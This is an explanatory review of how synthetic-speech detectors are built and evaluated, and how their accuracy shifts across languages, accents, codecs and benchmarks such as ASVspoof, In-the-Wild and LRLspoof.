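# How well synthetic speech detectors generalize across languages, accents and recording conditions

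## How synthetic speech detectors work and how their errors are measured

Synthetic speech detectors classify a recording as genuine speech, produced by a person, or synthetic speech, made by a machine from text or by converting another voice. Researchers call genuine speech "bona fide" and synthetic speech "spoofed", "fake" or "deepfake". Work on detectors began with automatic speaker verification, which checks a caller's identity by voice. Synthesizers (systems that produce synthetic speech) could defeat early verification systems even when their output sounded poor to people, so researchers built detectors to screen the audio first.

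ASVspoof, a series of public competitions that began in 2015, has supplied much of the field's data. According to Simon King's *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2025), detectors entered in the first competition were nearly perfect on synthesizers from their training data but very poor on one that was new to them. Such a difference between a detector's training data and the recordings it judges in use is called a shift. A new language, an unfamiliar accent or a phone line can have the same effect as a new synthesizer.

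### How machines produce speech

Most text-to-speech systems work in stages. A front-end converts the text into the words to be spoken, so that "£1.99" becomes "one pound ninety nine". An acoustic model predicts how the speech should change over time, and a waveform generator turns that prediction into audio. In many neural systems, the prediction is a mel spectrogram, a chart of the energy in each frequency band at each moment, and a network called a neural vocoder generates the waveform from it. The newest systems often use a language model to predict a string of discrete audio tokens, which the decoder of a neural codec turns into sound. A neural codec uses trained networks to compress audio and then rebuild it with some loss. Many of these systems can imitate a voice from a few seconds of recorded speech.

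Voice conversion starts from a recording. An encoder extracts what was said and removes as much of the speaker's identity as possible, and a decoder generates the same words in the target speaker's voice. The last step, as in text-to-speech, is a neural vocoder or neural codec, so the two kinds of synthetic speech carry similar traces.

Some of those traces are audible. A front-end may pronounce "Polish" like "polish", and an acoustic model may produce an accent that drifts mid-sentence. The waveform generator's errors, by contrast, run through the whole signal. A good generator can rebuild a natural recording almost perfectly from that recording's data, but an acoustic model's output always deviates somewhat from natural data, and the deviation ends up in the waveform. King concludes that all synthetic waveforms contain such artefacts, audible or not.

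### From recording to verdict

A detector takes a recording, commonly cut or repeated to about four seconds, and computes features, which are numbers that describe the sound. A classifier turns the features into a score. A higher score means the recording is more likely to be synthetic, though some papers reverse the scale. The operator picks a threshold, and the detector labels any recording that scores at or above it as synthetic. Detectors differ mostly in how they compute the features.

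*AASIST* (Jung, Heo and colleagues, 2021) introduced a network of the same name that works directly on the raw waveform, taking 64,600 samples as input. A layer of 70 filters splits the samples by frequency, and six blocks of convolutional layers turn the result into a map with frequency on one axis and time on the other. The network then summarizes the map twice, once by frequency band and once by moment, and treats each summary as a graph whose nodes all link to one another. Trained weights set how much each link counts. The network joins the two graphs so that it can combine an oddity in one band with an oddity at one moment. It then keeps only the highest-scoring nodes, which, according to *SpAArSIST* (2026), concentrates the later steps on the most suspicious parts of the signal. An extra node collects information from all the others, and a final layer outputs one number for "genuine"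 and one for "synthetic".

AASIST is a small detector with 297,000 parameters. Its equal error rate (EER) on the ASVspoof 2019 benchmark averaged 1.13% over three training runs, and the best run reached 0.83%. The EER is the error rate at the threshold where the false alarm rate equals the miss rate.

The second family puts a self-supervised encoder, a large network trained on unlabelled speech, in front of the classifier. Tak, Todisco and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic speaker verification spoofing and deepfake detection using wav2vec 2.0*, used XLS-R, which was trained on speech in 128 languages. During that training, stretches of each recording are hidden and the network learns to pick the right content for each gap from among decoys, which requires no synthetic speech. XLS-R outputs a vector of 1,024 numbers for every 20 milliseconds of audio. Tak and colleagues shortened the vectors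 to 128 numbers, fed them to AASIST in place of the output of its own filters, and trained the whole system on ASVspoof 2019.

The test used ASVspoof 2021 recordings that had passed through telephone and internet lines, unlike the training data. AASIST with its own filters had an equal error rate (EER) of 11.47%, and using XLS-R instead lowered it to 6.15%. Adding an attention layer and artificial noise in the training data reduced the EER to 0.82% with XLS-R, but only to 7.65% with the original filters. These figures are the best of three runs. Because the training and test speech came from the same studio corpus, the results measure performance under new transmission conditions but provide little evidence about new rooms or microphones.

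An audio language model is a text-generating model that also accepts sound. An encoder turns the recording into vectors, and the model processes them together with a written question, such as whether the speaker is a human or a machine. If testers can see the model's probabilities, they can use the probability of the answer "machine" as a score. If a service returns only the answer text, they have no threshold to adjust and can't compute an equal error rate (EER). They can only count how many human recordings the model labels as machine and how many machine recordings it labels as human.

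### False alarms, misses and the equal error rate

A detector can err in two ways. Its false alarm rate *F* is the share of genuine recordings that it calls synthetic, and its miss rate *M* is the share of synthetic recordings that it calls genuine. Both depend on the threshold *τ*. For a recording with score *s*:

$$F(\tau)=\frac{\text{genuine recordings with } s\ge\tau}{\text{all genuine recordings}},\qquad M(\tau)=\frac{\text{synthetic recordings with } s<\tau}{\text{all synthetic recordings}}$$

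Raising the threshold lowers *F* and raises *M*. The EER is the average of the two rates at the threshold where they are closest, as Kwok, Yip and colleagues (2025) set out in *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems*. An EER of about 50% is no better than chance. If the EER is far above 50%, the scores are reversed, with synthetic recordings mostly scoring lower than genuine ones.

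Suppose a detector gives these scores to ten genuine and ten synthetic recordings, on a scale with no fixed ends:

- Genuine: 3, 5, 8, 11, 14, 18, 22, 27, 35, 62
- Synthetic: 31, 58, 66, 71, 77, 82, 86, 90, 94, 97

At a threshold of 50, the detector wrongly flags one genuine recording (score 62) as synthetic and misses one synthetic recording (score 31). Both error rates are 10%, so the EER is also 10%. Now suppose recordings arrive over a new channel that shifts every score by the same amount, and the operator leaves the threshold at 50.

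| Scores | False alarm rate at 50 | Miss rate at 50 | EER |
|---|---|---|---|
| As listed | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| All 30 points higher | 40% | 0% | 10% |
| All 30 points lower | 0% | 50% | 10% |

The EER is the same in every row because the recordings stay in the same order and the calculation uses a new threshold each time (about 80 in the second row and 20 in the third). Someone using the detector cannot reset the threshold this way without recordings from the new channel that are already known to be real or synthetic. A fixed-threshold test, which keeps a threshold chosen on earlier data, reveals the failure that the EER misses.

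Kwok and colleagues found that replacing one subset of a test's data with another moved the equal error rate (EER) threshold from −3.78 to 1.95. They also paired the same 164 synthesizers with nine kinds of genuine speech. For one detector built on an XLS-R encoder, the average EER was 1% with news sentences from a studio corpus and 22% with one set of interviews. On those interviews, the detector's EER against its hardest synthesizer was 98%, which means its scores ranked genuine and synthetic speech in almost completely the wrong order. A detector's miss and false-alarm rates don't depend on how common synthetic speech is, but the probability that an alarm is correct does.

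### What a codec removes

Codecs save space by discarding sound that listeners will hardly miss. A traditional phone line carries roughly 300 to 3,400 hertz, which cuts off much of the hiss in sounds like "s" and "f". MP3 drops components that louder sounds nearby would mask, and stores the rest less precisely. Speech codecs for low data rates send a compact description of the voice, which the receiver uses to build an approximation. Each of these methods loses fine detail, some of which helps distinguish synthetic from genuine speech. Codecs also leave their own marks on both kinds of recording. Across the seven transmission conditions in the ASVspoof 2021 data, Tak and colleagues measured EERs from 2.06% to 19.09% for their plain XLS-R detector. The version with the attention layer and the noisy training data stayed below 1% in all seven, so a detector can learn to cope with at least some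 codecs.

### Three benchmarks

ASVspoof 2019 LA ("logical access", meaning synthetic speech as opposed to replayed recordings) has been the usual training set. Its genuine speech comes from VCTK, a corpus of English read aloud in a semi-anechoic chamber. Six algorithms produced the synthetic speech in the training and development sets, and thirteen others produced it in the evaluation set. The evaluation therefore tests detectors on new synthesizers, but in the same language and with the same studio sound.

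MLAAD, the Multi-Language Audio Anti-Spoofing Dataset, widens the range of languages. *A Survey on Speech Deepfake Detection* (2024) lists it with 54 text-to-speech models in 23 languages, and it has since grown to 205 models in 54 languages, according to *MLAAD* (2024). In that paper's comparison on eight test sets, training on MLAAD gave the best result on four and training on ASVspoof 2019 gave the best result on the other four. MLAAD's matching genuine speech comes from M-AILABS, a collection of audiobook readings. *Segmented vs. Contextual Phoneme Encoding for Cross-Language Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) combines the two for eight European languages. M-AILABS covers few other languages, so for most of MLAAD's languages a tester has to find genuine speech elsewhere or measure only how often a detector misses synthetic speech.

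Doubts about ASVspoof led to the In-the-Wild dataset. By 2022, new detectors had error rates of one or two percent on ASVspoof in published results, but Müller, Czempin and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?* that nobody had evaluated them on anything else. They collected 219 video and audio files openly presented as deepfakes, such as "Donald Trump reads Star Wars", and cut them into clips. They also gathered genuine speech by the same 58 English-speaking politicians and celebrities from podcasts and speeches, matching background noise and style where they could. The dataset contains 17.2 hours of synthetic speech and 20.7 hours of genuine speech.

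"Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?" rebuilt twelve detectors, trained them all on ASVspoof 2019 and tested them on both ASVspoof and In-the-Wild. The equal error rate (EER) of RawGAT-ST, the predecessor of AASIST, rose from 1.2% on ASVspoof to 37.2% on In-the-Wild. The best result on In-the-Wild was 33.9%, from a raw-waveform network called RawNet2. One small convolutional network went from 7.5% to 72.5%, much worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Training RawNet2 on all of ASVspoof 2019, including the evaluation set, only lowered its EER on In-the-Wild to 33.1%, so more data of the same kind barely helped.

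None of the twelve detectors used a self-supervised encoder. The experiment showed that benchmark results did not hold for the collected clips, but it could not show why, because the clips differed from ASVspoof in synthesizers, microphones, speaking style and compression all at once. *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (2025) still cites the experiment as evidence that benchmarks overstate performance, and other researchers have since tested detectors on newer clips from social media.

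### The silence shortcut

One reason for such failures is shortcut learning: training rewards any feature that separates the two classes in the training data, even one unrelated to the task. Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) described an example in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*. Genuine clips in ASVspoof 2019 had much longer silences before and after the speech than many of the synthetic ones. Developers usually trim silence from the data they use to train text-to-speech systems, so the systems produce hardly any.

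To test how well the length of the opening silence reveals whether speech is synthetic, researchers trained a small network on only that length, in seconds. Its equal error rate (EER) was 15.1%. RawNet2's EER was 3.6% when it trained on the original recordings and 15.5% when the researchers trimmed the silences before training. Another network trained with the silences in place, and its EER rose from 7.35% to 35.32% when the researchers trimmed only the test recordings.

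The shortcut does not account for all of that loss. Trimming also removes the faint room and microphone noise in a real recording's silence, which is fair evidence because a synthesizer may fail to imitate it. The network that used only the length of the silence avoids this ambiguity. Its results show that length alone was a strong cue, and a forger can change it by adding a second of silence.

Removing the silences did not close the gap to In-the-Wild, however. Müller, Evans and colleagues (2024), in *Harder or Different?*, trimmed them from all their data and asked whether newer synthetic speech is harder to detect or merely different. Let *E*(A→W) be the EER of a detector that trains on ASVspoof 2019 and is tested on In-the-Wild, and so on for the other combinations. Then the loss splits in two:

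$$E(A\to W)-E(A\to A)=\underbrace{E(W\to W)-E(A\to A)}_{\text{hardness}}+\underbrace{E(A\to W)-E(W\to W)}_{\text{difference}}$$

For a detector with a self-supervised encoder, performance fell by 30.3 percentage points, of which only 0.1 came from the In-the-Wild clips being harder to classify. RawNet2 had a lower error rate when trained and tested on In-the-Wild than when trained and tested on ASVspoof. The In-the-Wild clips evidently contain usable traces of synthesis, but training on ASVspoof does not teach a detector to use them. However, because the training and test clips came from the same collection, the low error within In-the-Wild could rest partly on shortcuts that nobody has spotted yet.

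King, a professor of speech processing at the University of Edinburgh, judges in a May 2025 report, revised in November 2026, that when silence is not available as a cue, the leading detectors essentially detect low-level artefacts in the waveform. As evidence, he cites a detector trained on natural speech that had been passed through neural codecs. It then detected speech from an unfamiliar text-to-speech system that used a neural codec, so it must have responded to traces left by the codec rather than to any flaw in how the system spoke. He also cites work in which detectors had trouble with familiar synthesizers after changes as small as a new random seed.

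King presents this as his own opinion. He completed his literature review in March 2025 and describes the later revisions as minor, so his judgement carries less weight for detectors that appeared after that. He also expects that neural codecs may replace MP3 and older codecs in online video and internet calls. If he is right on both points, genuine speech sent through neural codecs would carry the same residue as synthetic speech, and a detector that depends on that residue would raise false alarms.

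## Eleven detectors tested on synthetic speech in 66 languages

The In-the-Wild clips differed from ASVspoof in too many ways to tell which difference hurt the detectors. In *When Spoof Detectors Travel*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate one difference, language. They generated 2,732 hours of synthetic speech in 66 languages and ran 11 publicly available detectors on it. They named the corpus LRLspoof after its 45 low-resource languages. They counted a language as low-resource if Common Voice, a collection of volunteer-recorded speech, had less than 100 hours of people reading set sentences in it.

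### How the test works

The researchers used 24 open-source synthesizers, ranging from eSpeak NG, an older non-neural program, to recent voice-cloning systems such as XTTS-v2 and Chatterbox. For each combination of synthesizer and language, they generated speech from short public texts using the default voice and settings for that language. The amount of audio ranges from 11.5 hours in Tuvan to 175 hours in Sakha. No synthesizer covers every language. In 45 languages (not the same 45 as above), a single synthesizer produced all the clips.

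The detectors range from networks that analyse how the sound's frequencies change over time to classifiers built on large self-supervised encoders. One, ssl_aasist, is Tak and colleagues' combination of XLS-R and AASIST. Another, aasist3, is a later variant of AASIST from Borodin's own group in Moscow.

LRLspoof contains no genuine speech, so nobody can compute a false alarm rate or an equal error rate (EER) on it. Borodin and colleagues therefore set each detector's threshold on a pool of six older benchmarks, most of them in English: ASVspoof 5, two parts of ASVspoof 2021, In-the-Wild, DFADD and ADD 2022. They chose the threshold that gives the EER on the whole pool and applied this fixed threshold to every clip in LRLspoof.

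The result for each language is the share of synthetic clips that the detector correctly labels as synthetic, which the paper calls the spoof rejection rate (SRR). In this study a higher score means that a recording is more likely to be genuine, so a detector rejects a clip when its score *s* falls below the threshold *τ*:

$$\text{SRR}(\tau)=\frac{\text{synthetic clips with } s<\tau}{\text{all synthetic clips}}$$

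If 340 of 1,000 clips score below the threshold, the rejection rate is 34%. The remaining 66% is the miss rate.

The table gives each detector's EER on the pooled benchmarks, followed by its rejection rates on LRLspoof. The two averages weight every language equally.

| Detector | EER on pooled benchmarks | Rejection rate, all 66 languages | Rejection rate, 45 low-resource languages | Rejection rate, English |
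|---|---|---|---|---|
| aasist3 | 41.1% | 90.4% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| w2v2_300 | 33.0% | 80.5% | 83.9% | 62.3% |
| df_arena_1b | 37.0% | 71.1% | 73.6% | 87.1% |
| df_arena_500 | 33.4% | 63.5% | 67.3% | 40.0% |
| tcm_add | 6.0% | 45.9% | 51.3% | 12.9% |
| ssl_aasist | 17.4% | 45.6% | 50.1% | 10.6% |
| rescapsguard | 45.1% | 41.3% | 40.8% | 13.3% |
| sls | 16.3% | 36.0% | 39.7% | 11.3% |
| nes2net | 16.5% | 34.2% | 38.3% | 5.8% |
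| res2tcn | 38.8% | 33.1% | 37.4% | 0.8% |
| w2v2_1b | 24.9% | 26.8% | 30.3% | 7.9% |

The pooled EER of 6.0% for tcm_add is probably a misprint, because its error rates on most of the six benchmarks are close to those of sls and ssl_aasist, whose pooled EERs are 16% and 17%.

### Why a high rejection rate may mean little

The detector aasist3 has the highest rejection rate in the study, catching 90% of the synthetic speech in LRLspoof, but it is probably not the best detector. Its pooled EER is 41%, meaning that at the same threshold it wrongly flags 41% of the genuine recordings in the pool and catches only 59% of the synthetic ones, which is not much better than guessing.

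The LRLspoof clips may be easier for aasist3 to recognize as synthetic than the benchmark clips, or something about the new recordings may push all of its scores towards "synthetic". In the second case, it would also flag most genuine speech in these languages. Even a detector that called every recording synthetic would have a rejection rate of 100%, so telling the two explanations apart would require testing on genuine speech.

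The same doubt applies to the other high scores. All four detectors that reject more than half of the clips on average have pooled EERs between 33% and 41%. The detectors that best separated genuine from synthetic speech on the benchmarks, such as sls and nes2net, reject well under half of the clips. Borodin and colleagues' dataset card, *LRLspoof*, adds a twelfth detector, Spectra-0, with an average rejection rate of 97.1%, but gives no false alarm rate for it either.

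Low rejection rates are easier to interpret. For example, nes2net rejects 0.01% of the Catalan clips, so it fails to detect synthetic Catalan speech at that threshold, regardless of how it classifies genuine speech. The detector may be unable to distinguish synthetic from genuine Catalan speech, or it may still rank them correctly and need only a new threshold.

Borodin and colleagues deliberately left out genuine speech. Taking it from existing datasets would have meant that the genuine and synthetic recordings came from different sources, and a detector might have told them apart by source. They think a sound benchmark needs genuine recordings that match the synthetic ones in language, speaker, text and channel. Such matching also matters for tests before deployment. *MLAAD* instead relies on genuine speech from a separate dataset.

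The worry is reasonable, because Kwok and colleagues' results depended heavily on the choice of genuine speech. But without any genuine speech, the test can't show whether aasist3 flags nearly everything as synthetic. Even imperfectly matched recordings in a few of the languages would have shown this. They would not have supported a precise error rate, but a false alarm rate of 90% in Danish, for example, would have been hard to attribute to the choice of microphone alone.

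### Large gaps between languages

Individual detectors' rejection rates vary enormously from one language to another. In the widest gap that Borodin and colleagues highlight, nes2net rejects 0.01% of clips in Catalan and 99.80% in Chechen. They also highlight df_arena_500, which rejects 94.83% in Marathi and 4.69% in Nepali. They take such gaps as a sign that detectors may rely on features of particular languages "even when the attack generator remains fixed".

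In both examples, however, the synthesizer changes along with the language. According to the *LRLspoof* card, aHoTTS and Piper produced the Catalan clips, and Silero produced the Chechen ones. Indic-TTS produced the Marathi clips, and Piper produced the Nepali ones. Differences between synthesizers could therefore explain these gaps entirely.

The paper's better evidence comes from comparing two languages whose clips were made with the same synthesizer. Piper, for example, generated all the Danish and Welsh clips. The detector aasist3 flags 99.85% of the Danish clips as synthetic but only 0.24% of the Welsh ones, while nes2net flags 0.14% of the Danish clips and 97.32% of the Welsh ones.

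Under Parler-TTS, the gap between English and Polish is 94.46 percentage points for w2v2_300 and 82.06 points for df_arena_500. Under Indic-TTS, the gap between Hindi and Odia is 75.38 points for rescapsguard and 59.22 points for res2tcn. The paper does not state which language in each pair had the higher rate.

The exact gap sizes are somewhat uncertain because the paper's tables do not always agree. When a single synthesizer supplied all the clips in both languages, the gap should equal the difference between the two languages' overall rejection rates. For sls in Moksha and Chechen, both from Silero, that difference is 29.67 points, but the paper lists a gap of 50.06. For ssl_aasist in Danish and Welsh, the difference is 86.30 points and the listed gap is 69.39. Borodin and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. For aasist3, the gap between Danish and Welsh is about 99.5 points by either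 measure.

### Whether language is the cause

Borodin and colleagues conclude that language can act as an independent source of shift. Showing this requires a comparison in which only the language changes. Their comparisons keep the synthesizer's name the same, but a single name, such as Piper, can cover dozens of separately trained models.

Piper is free software that uses a separate model file for each voice, which users download themselves, according to its documentation, *Piper*. Each voice has its own description and licence. In 2024 the Danish folder of *piper-voices*, Rhasspy's public collection of these files, contained one voice, "talesyntese". In January 2025 the Welsh folder also contained one, "gwryw_gogleddol" (Welsh for "northern male").

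In *Welsh Language Medium*, str20tbl, a contributor to the collection, credits a Welsh voice to the Language Technologies Unit at Bangor University. The unit has since released another Welsh voice, which has three speaker variants and was trained on Welsh and English recordings, including public-domain audiobooks (Bangor University, *cy_GB-bu_tts*, 2025). Borodin and colleagues do not state which Welsh voice they used. Whichever it was, switching from Danish to Welsh changed the trained model, the speaker and the training recordings as well as the language.

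Welsh is one of eight languages in which Piper produced all the clips. The others help to show how unusual it is:

| Language | aasist3 | nes2net | sls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 99.85% | 0.14% | 2.94% |
| Farsi | 99.97% | 0.01% | 20.44% |
| Icelandic | 100.00% | 0.00% | 0.31% |
| Indonesian | 99.98% | 0.00% | 0.11% |
| Luxembourgish | 93.83% | 0.19% | 25.82% |
| Nepali | 99.92% | 0.07% | 8.05% |
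| Slovenian | 100.00% | 1.38% | 69.00% |
| Welsh | 0.24% | 97.32% | 83.72% |

For aasist3 and nes2net, seven languages as different as Danish, Farsi and Indonesian give almost the same result, and only Welsh differs. An oddity in one Welsh voice would produce this pattern. A property of the Welsh language could too, but only if none of the other seven languages share it. For sls, the result for Slovenian is nearly as high as for Welsh, so a single odd voice cannot explain every difference in the table.

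Silero is another collection of text-to-speech models. In Chechen, Kalmyk, Mari, Nogai and Ossetian, nes2net rejects at least 90% of the Silero clips and rescapsguard at most 7%. In Erzya, Khakas and Moksha, nes2net rejects at most 5% and rescapsguard at least 86%. These groups do not match how the languages are related. The first five languages belong to five different families, and the second group includes relatives of two of them. Khakas is Turkic, like Nogai, and Erzya and Moksha are Uralic, like Mari.

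If the detectors were reacting to the sounds or rhythms of a language, related languages should usually fall into the same group. A shared property of the voices, such as the model version or the recording equipment, would explain the grouping better. This is a guess, because neither the paper nor the dataset card identifies the voices. Avar, the ninth language that relies on Silero alone, fits neither group because both detectors reject most of its clips.

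The same confound affects MMS-TTS, a family of text-to-speech models from Meta. The *LRLspoof* card links to a different model for each of the seven MMS-TTS languages. All the Dutch and Latvian clips come from MMS-TTS, and df_arena_500 rejects 18% of the Dutch clips and 58% of the Latvian ones. This difference may be due to the models rather than the languages. According to the links, the MMS-TTS clips labelled Armenian come from a model for Western Armenian, and those labelled Azerbaijani from one for South Azerbaijani. Other synthesizers' clips under the same labels may be in a different variety of the language.

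Comparing English with Polish under Parler-TTS is stronger evidence. The card links both languages to the same multilingual model, so the 94-point gap for w2v2_300 can't come from a change of model. It could still come from a difference in voice, because the researchers used the default voice for each language and do not name it. It could also come from the training recordings, which largely differ between languages, because the model may reproduce their noise and room sound along with the speech.

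The synthesizers OuteTTS and Chatterbox allow a similar check, which Borodin and colleagues do not discuss. OuteTTS produced all the clips in Belarusian and Lithuanian, and the card links both languages to the same model. df_arena_500 rejects 21% of the Belarusian clips and 93% of the Lithuanian ones, while aasist3 rejects about 98% in both languages.

The results for Chatterbox, which produced all the clips in Finnish, Malay, Norwegian and Swahili, point the other way. These languages come from four different families, yet the rejection rates of ten of the eleven detectors differ by less than 20 points across them. For two of the ten, nes2net and w2v2_1b, this is uninformative because they reject almost nothing in any of the four languages. But rescapsguard stays between 47% and 53%, when its rates could have varied far more. The eleventh detector, w2v2_300, rejects 17% in Finnish and 63%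 in Malay. Chatterbox copies a voice from a sample, so the clips in all four languages could share one voice, but the paper does not say whether they do.

Language may well have some effect of its own, as the results from Parler-TTS and OuteTTS suggest. But the gap of more than 99 points between Danish and Welsh, one of the largest in the study, is between speech samples that also differed in model and voice. The Silero results seem to reflect differences between voices more than between languages. To separate the effects of voice and language, researchers would need several voices in each language, or one model that speaks several languages in the same voice. Even then, the model would need training recordings of similar quality in each language.

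The evidence still supports the paper's narrower conclusion that rejection depends on the particular pairing of synthesizer and language. Whatever the cause, this is a problem for anyone choosing a detector, because a good result on Piper's Danish voice is weak evidence of how the detector will handle Piper's Welsh voice.

### Higher rejection in low-resource languages

Researchers commonly assume that detectors do worse in languages with little recorded speech. *SEA-Spoof* (2025), which introduced a dataset for South-East Asia, says in its abstract that detectors trained on high-resource languages "collapse" on the region's languages. Borodin and colleagues write that several of their detectors "degrade noticeably under low-resource conditions".

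The paper's summary table shows the opposite. Ten of the eleven detectors have a higher average rejection rate in the 45 low-resource languages than over all 66. The exception, rescapsguard, has a slightly lower rate in the low-resource languages (40.8%) than over all 66 (41.3%). When the average weights each clip equally instead of each language, all eleven have a higher rate in the low-resource group.

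These differences look small partly because the low-resource languages make up two thirds of the full set. The averages imply that tcm_add rejects about 34% of clips in the other 21 languages, compared with 51% in the low-resource ones. For the ten detectors that improve, the gap between the two groups ranges from about 8 to 17 percentage points.

Nine of the eleven detectors reject a smaller share of synthetic clips in English than they do on average, even though most of the data used to set their thresholds is English. nes2net rejects 5.8% in English and 34.2% on average, and an unfamiliar language cannot explain why it misses 94% of synthetic English.

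The choice of synthesizers is a more likely reason. The English clips all come from neural systems (FastPitch, Kokoro, MeloTTS and Parler-TTS). eSpeak NG, which uses an older method that sounds robotic, produced all the Turkmen clips, and res2tcn rejects all of them, compared with 0.8% of the English clips. Many of the smaller languages in the corpus have only a few open-source synthesizers. If those tend to leave more obvious traces, rejection rates will be higher there regardless of how well detectors handle the language.

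The higher rates therefore don't show that speakers of low-resource languages are better protected. A forger could use a newer synthesizer than the ones in the corpus. The detectors may also be more likely to flag any unfamiliar speech, which would raise the rejection rate but also cause more false alarms on genuine recordings of people who speak these languages. LRLspoof can't be used to check this because it has no genuine recordings.

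## Detectors trained on some languages and tested on others

Unlike LRLspoof, a test with both genuine and synthetic speech can show whether a detector still separates the two in a new language. *Towards Quantifying and Reducing Language Mismatch Effects in Cross-Lingual Speech Anti-Spoofing* (2024) was an early attempt to measure how much worse detectors trained only on English perform in other languages. The equal error rate (EER) barely changes in some later experiments and quadruples in one.

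### Subtracting the language from a recording's features

A self-supervised encoder's output reflects both the language being spoken and any traces of synthesis. A classifier trained on Thai may therefore treat something typical of Thai as a sign of genuine speech. In *Language Orthogonalization for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Audio Deepfake Detection*, Kim, Um and Kim (2026) tried to remove the language information from the encoder's output without using any speech from the test language.

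They describe each recording with two vectors. The vector *x* has 2,048 numbers and comes from the encoder, pooled over time and averaged over layers. The vector *g* has 256 numbers and comes from a separate network that other researchers trained to identify languages. Because *g* is a position in a continuous space and not a label, that network can compute it for a language missing from the detector's training data.

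Kim and colleagues then take the genuine recordings in the training languages, stack their vectors as the rows of *X* and *G*, and find the matrix *W* that best predicts *x* from *g*:

$$W^*=\arg\min_W\|X-GW\|^2+\lambda\|W\|^2=(G^\top G+\lambda I)^{-1}G^\top X$$

This is ridge regression, or least squares with a penalty *λ* (0.1 in the main results) that keeps the entries of *W* small. For every recording, genuine or synthetic, they subtract what *g* predicts:

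$$x_{\text{orth}}=x-gW^*$$

If *λ* were zero, the remainders of the fitted recordings would be exactly orthogonal to the columns of *G*, which is where the method gets its name. The fit uses no synthetic speech, so *W* can't absorb traces of synthesis.

Suppose *x* had only two numbers and *g* only one. Genuine speech has *g* = 1 and *x* = (2, 1) in language A, and *g* = −1 and *x* = (−2, −1) in language B. Without the penalty, *W* is (2, 1); with *λ* = 0.1 it shrinks to about (1.90, 0.95). Suppose also that synthesis adds 1 to the second number. In a new language with *g* = 3, genuine speech lies at (6, 3) and synthetic speech at (6, 4). A detector trained on language A to flag anything whose second number exceeds 1.5 would flag both. Subtracting 3 × (2, 1) moves them to (0, 0) and (0, 1), the same points where genuine and synthetic speech in A and B end up. This works because the new language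 lies on the same line as A and B, but real languages may not.

Kim and colleagues used SEA-Spoof's recordings in Hindi, Tamil, Thai, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Malay. They held out each combination of one to five languages in turn, trained a simple classifier (logistic regression) on the rest, and repeated this with six encoders whose weights stayed fixed.

| Languages held out | Average EER of six encoders | After subtraction | EER with XLS-R | After subtraction |
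|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.08% | 3.73% | 1.62% | 1.58% |
| 2 | 5.42% | 4.76% | 2.36% | 2.14% |
| 3 | 7.06% | 6.19% | 3.59% | 2.89% |
| 4 | 9.83% | 8.19% | 6.36% | 4.24% |
| 5 | 14.67% | 12.44% | 11.56% | 7.77% |

Subtraction lowered the average EER for every encoder at every number of held-out languages. But when Kim and colleagues split the single-language results by region, it raised 3 of the 18 averages across the six encoders. With XLS-R, for example, subtraction cut the EER between South Asian and Southeast Asian languages from 11.72% to 9.18%, but raised it from 3.33% to 4.05% between languages of the same region.

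XLS-R's regional figures average about 8% before subtraction, well below the 11.56% in the table. This difference would arise if the languages need different thresholds and the table's figure comes from applying one threshold to all five together, though Kim and colleagues do not say so.

The choice of training languages mattered more than the subtraction. XLS-R trained on two languages from the same region had an EER of 10.82%, which subtraction reduced to 6.44%. When it was trained on one South Asian and one Southeast Asian language, its EER was 3.03% without subtraction.

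Kim and colleagues also measured the distance between the languages' average *g* vectors, and found that the EER rises with this distance for all six encoders. They conclude that distance determines how hard the transfer is. For XLS-R, though, nearly all of the effect comes from the gap between the two Indian languages and the other four. Within Southeast Asia, the EER for transfer between the mainland languages (Thai and Vietnamese) and the maritime ones (Indonesian and Malay) was 3.75%, hardly more than the 3.33% within regions.

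Hindi and Tamil belong to unrelated families, so common ancestry can't explain why they are close. Kim and colleagues attribute it to neighbouring languages growing alike, but shared recording conditions would produce much the same pattern in the data. Judging by *Bridging the SEA Gap* (Phukan, Girish and colleagues, 2026), SEA-Spoof's genuine speech comes from different collections for different languages, so a map fitted on it may remove the effects of rooms and microphones along with those of language. That would still be useful, but the result would be less about language.

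In *Linguistic bias mitigation for spoofing detection*, Dao, Matrouf and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the same dependence during training by using gradient reversal, which pushes a detector towards features from which a second network cannot recover linguistic content.

### Which sounds carry the evidence

A detector that works in a new language must be using something the languages share. *Segmented vs. Contextual Phoneme Encoding for Cross-Language Audio Deepfake Detection* trained detectors on German, English and Spanish from MLAAD and tested them on French, Italian, Polish, Russian and Ukrainian. It used an alignment program to locate each sound in a recording, then sorted the sounds into eight categories that exist across languages, including plosives (such as "p"), fricatives ("f"), nasals ("m"), single vowels and silence.

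They compared two ways of encoding sounds with an encoder called WavLM-Large. The first cut out each sound and encoded it alone. The second encoded the whole recording and averaged the output over the stretch each sound occupies, so that each sound's vector also reflected its surroundings. The best EER over the five new languages was 13.32% for isolated sounds and 3.31% for sounds encoded in context.

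The researchers also trained a separate detector for each category:

| Category | EER, isolated | EER, with context |
|---|---|---|
| Single vowels | 37.43% | 5.18% |
| Silence | 16.37% | 5.51% |
| Plosives | 40.52% | 8.99% |
| Nasals | 41.55% | 9.73% |
| Fricatives | 37.39% | 10.69% |
| Affricates (such as "ch") | 44.13% | 17.49% |

Vowels and silence are the strongest single cues with context, but only silence is of any use without it. With context, a vowel's vector also carries information about neighbouring sounds, so the result does not show that the evidence is in the vowel itself. An ordinary classifier on the whole recording did better than the version with sorted sounds and context for all six encoders in the study. With WavLM-Large, for example, the error rates were 1.59% for the ordinary classifier and 4.03% for the sorted version.

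Masking the silences in the test recordings raised the equal error rate (EER) from 12.34% to 35.71% for isolated sounds, but only from 4.03% to 6.24% with context. With both XLS-R and context, the EER rose from 2.41% to 2.61%.

### Whether silence is a fact about speech

The length of the silences in a recording mostly depends on how someone prepared the files. In ASVspoof 2019, for example, genuine recordings have longer silences. Elabid and Arar (2026), in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, trained a classifier on each of the 12 layers of a smaller WavLM encoder. When they trimmed the silences at both ends of the ASVspoof test recordings only, the EER rose by 6.3 to 19.9 percentage points, depending on the layer. In FakeAVCeleb, a collection of manipulated videos, it is the clips with fake audio that open with a silence, according to *DeepFake Doctor* (2025). A detector that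 learned from ASVspoof to associate silence with genuine speech would classify those clips as genuine.

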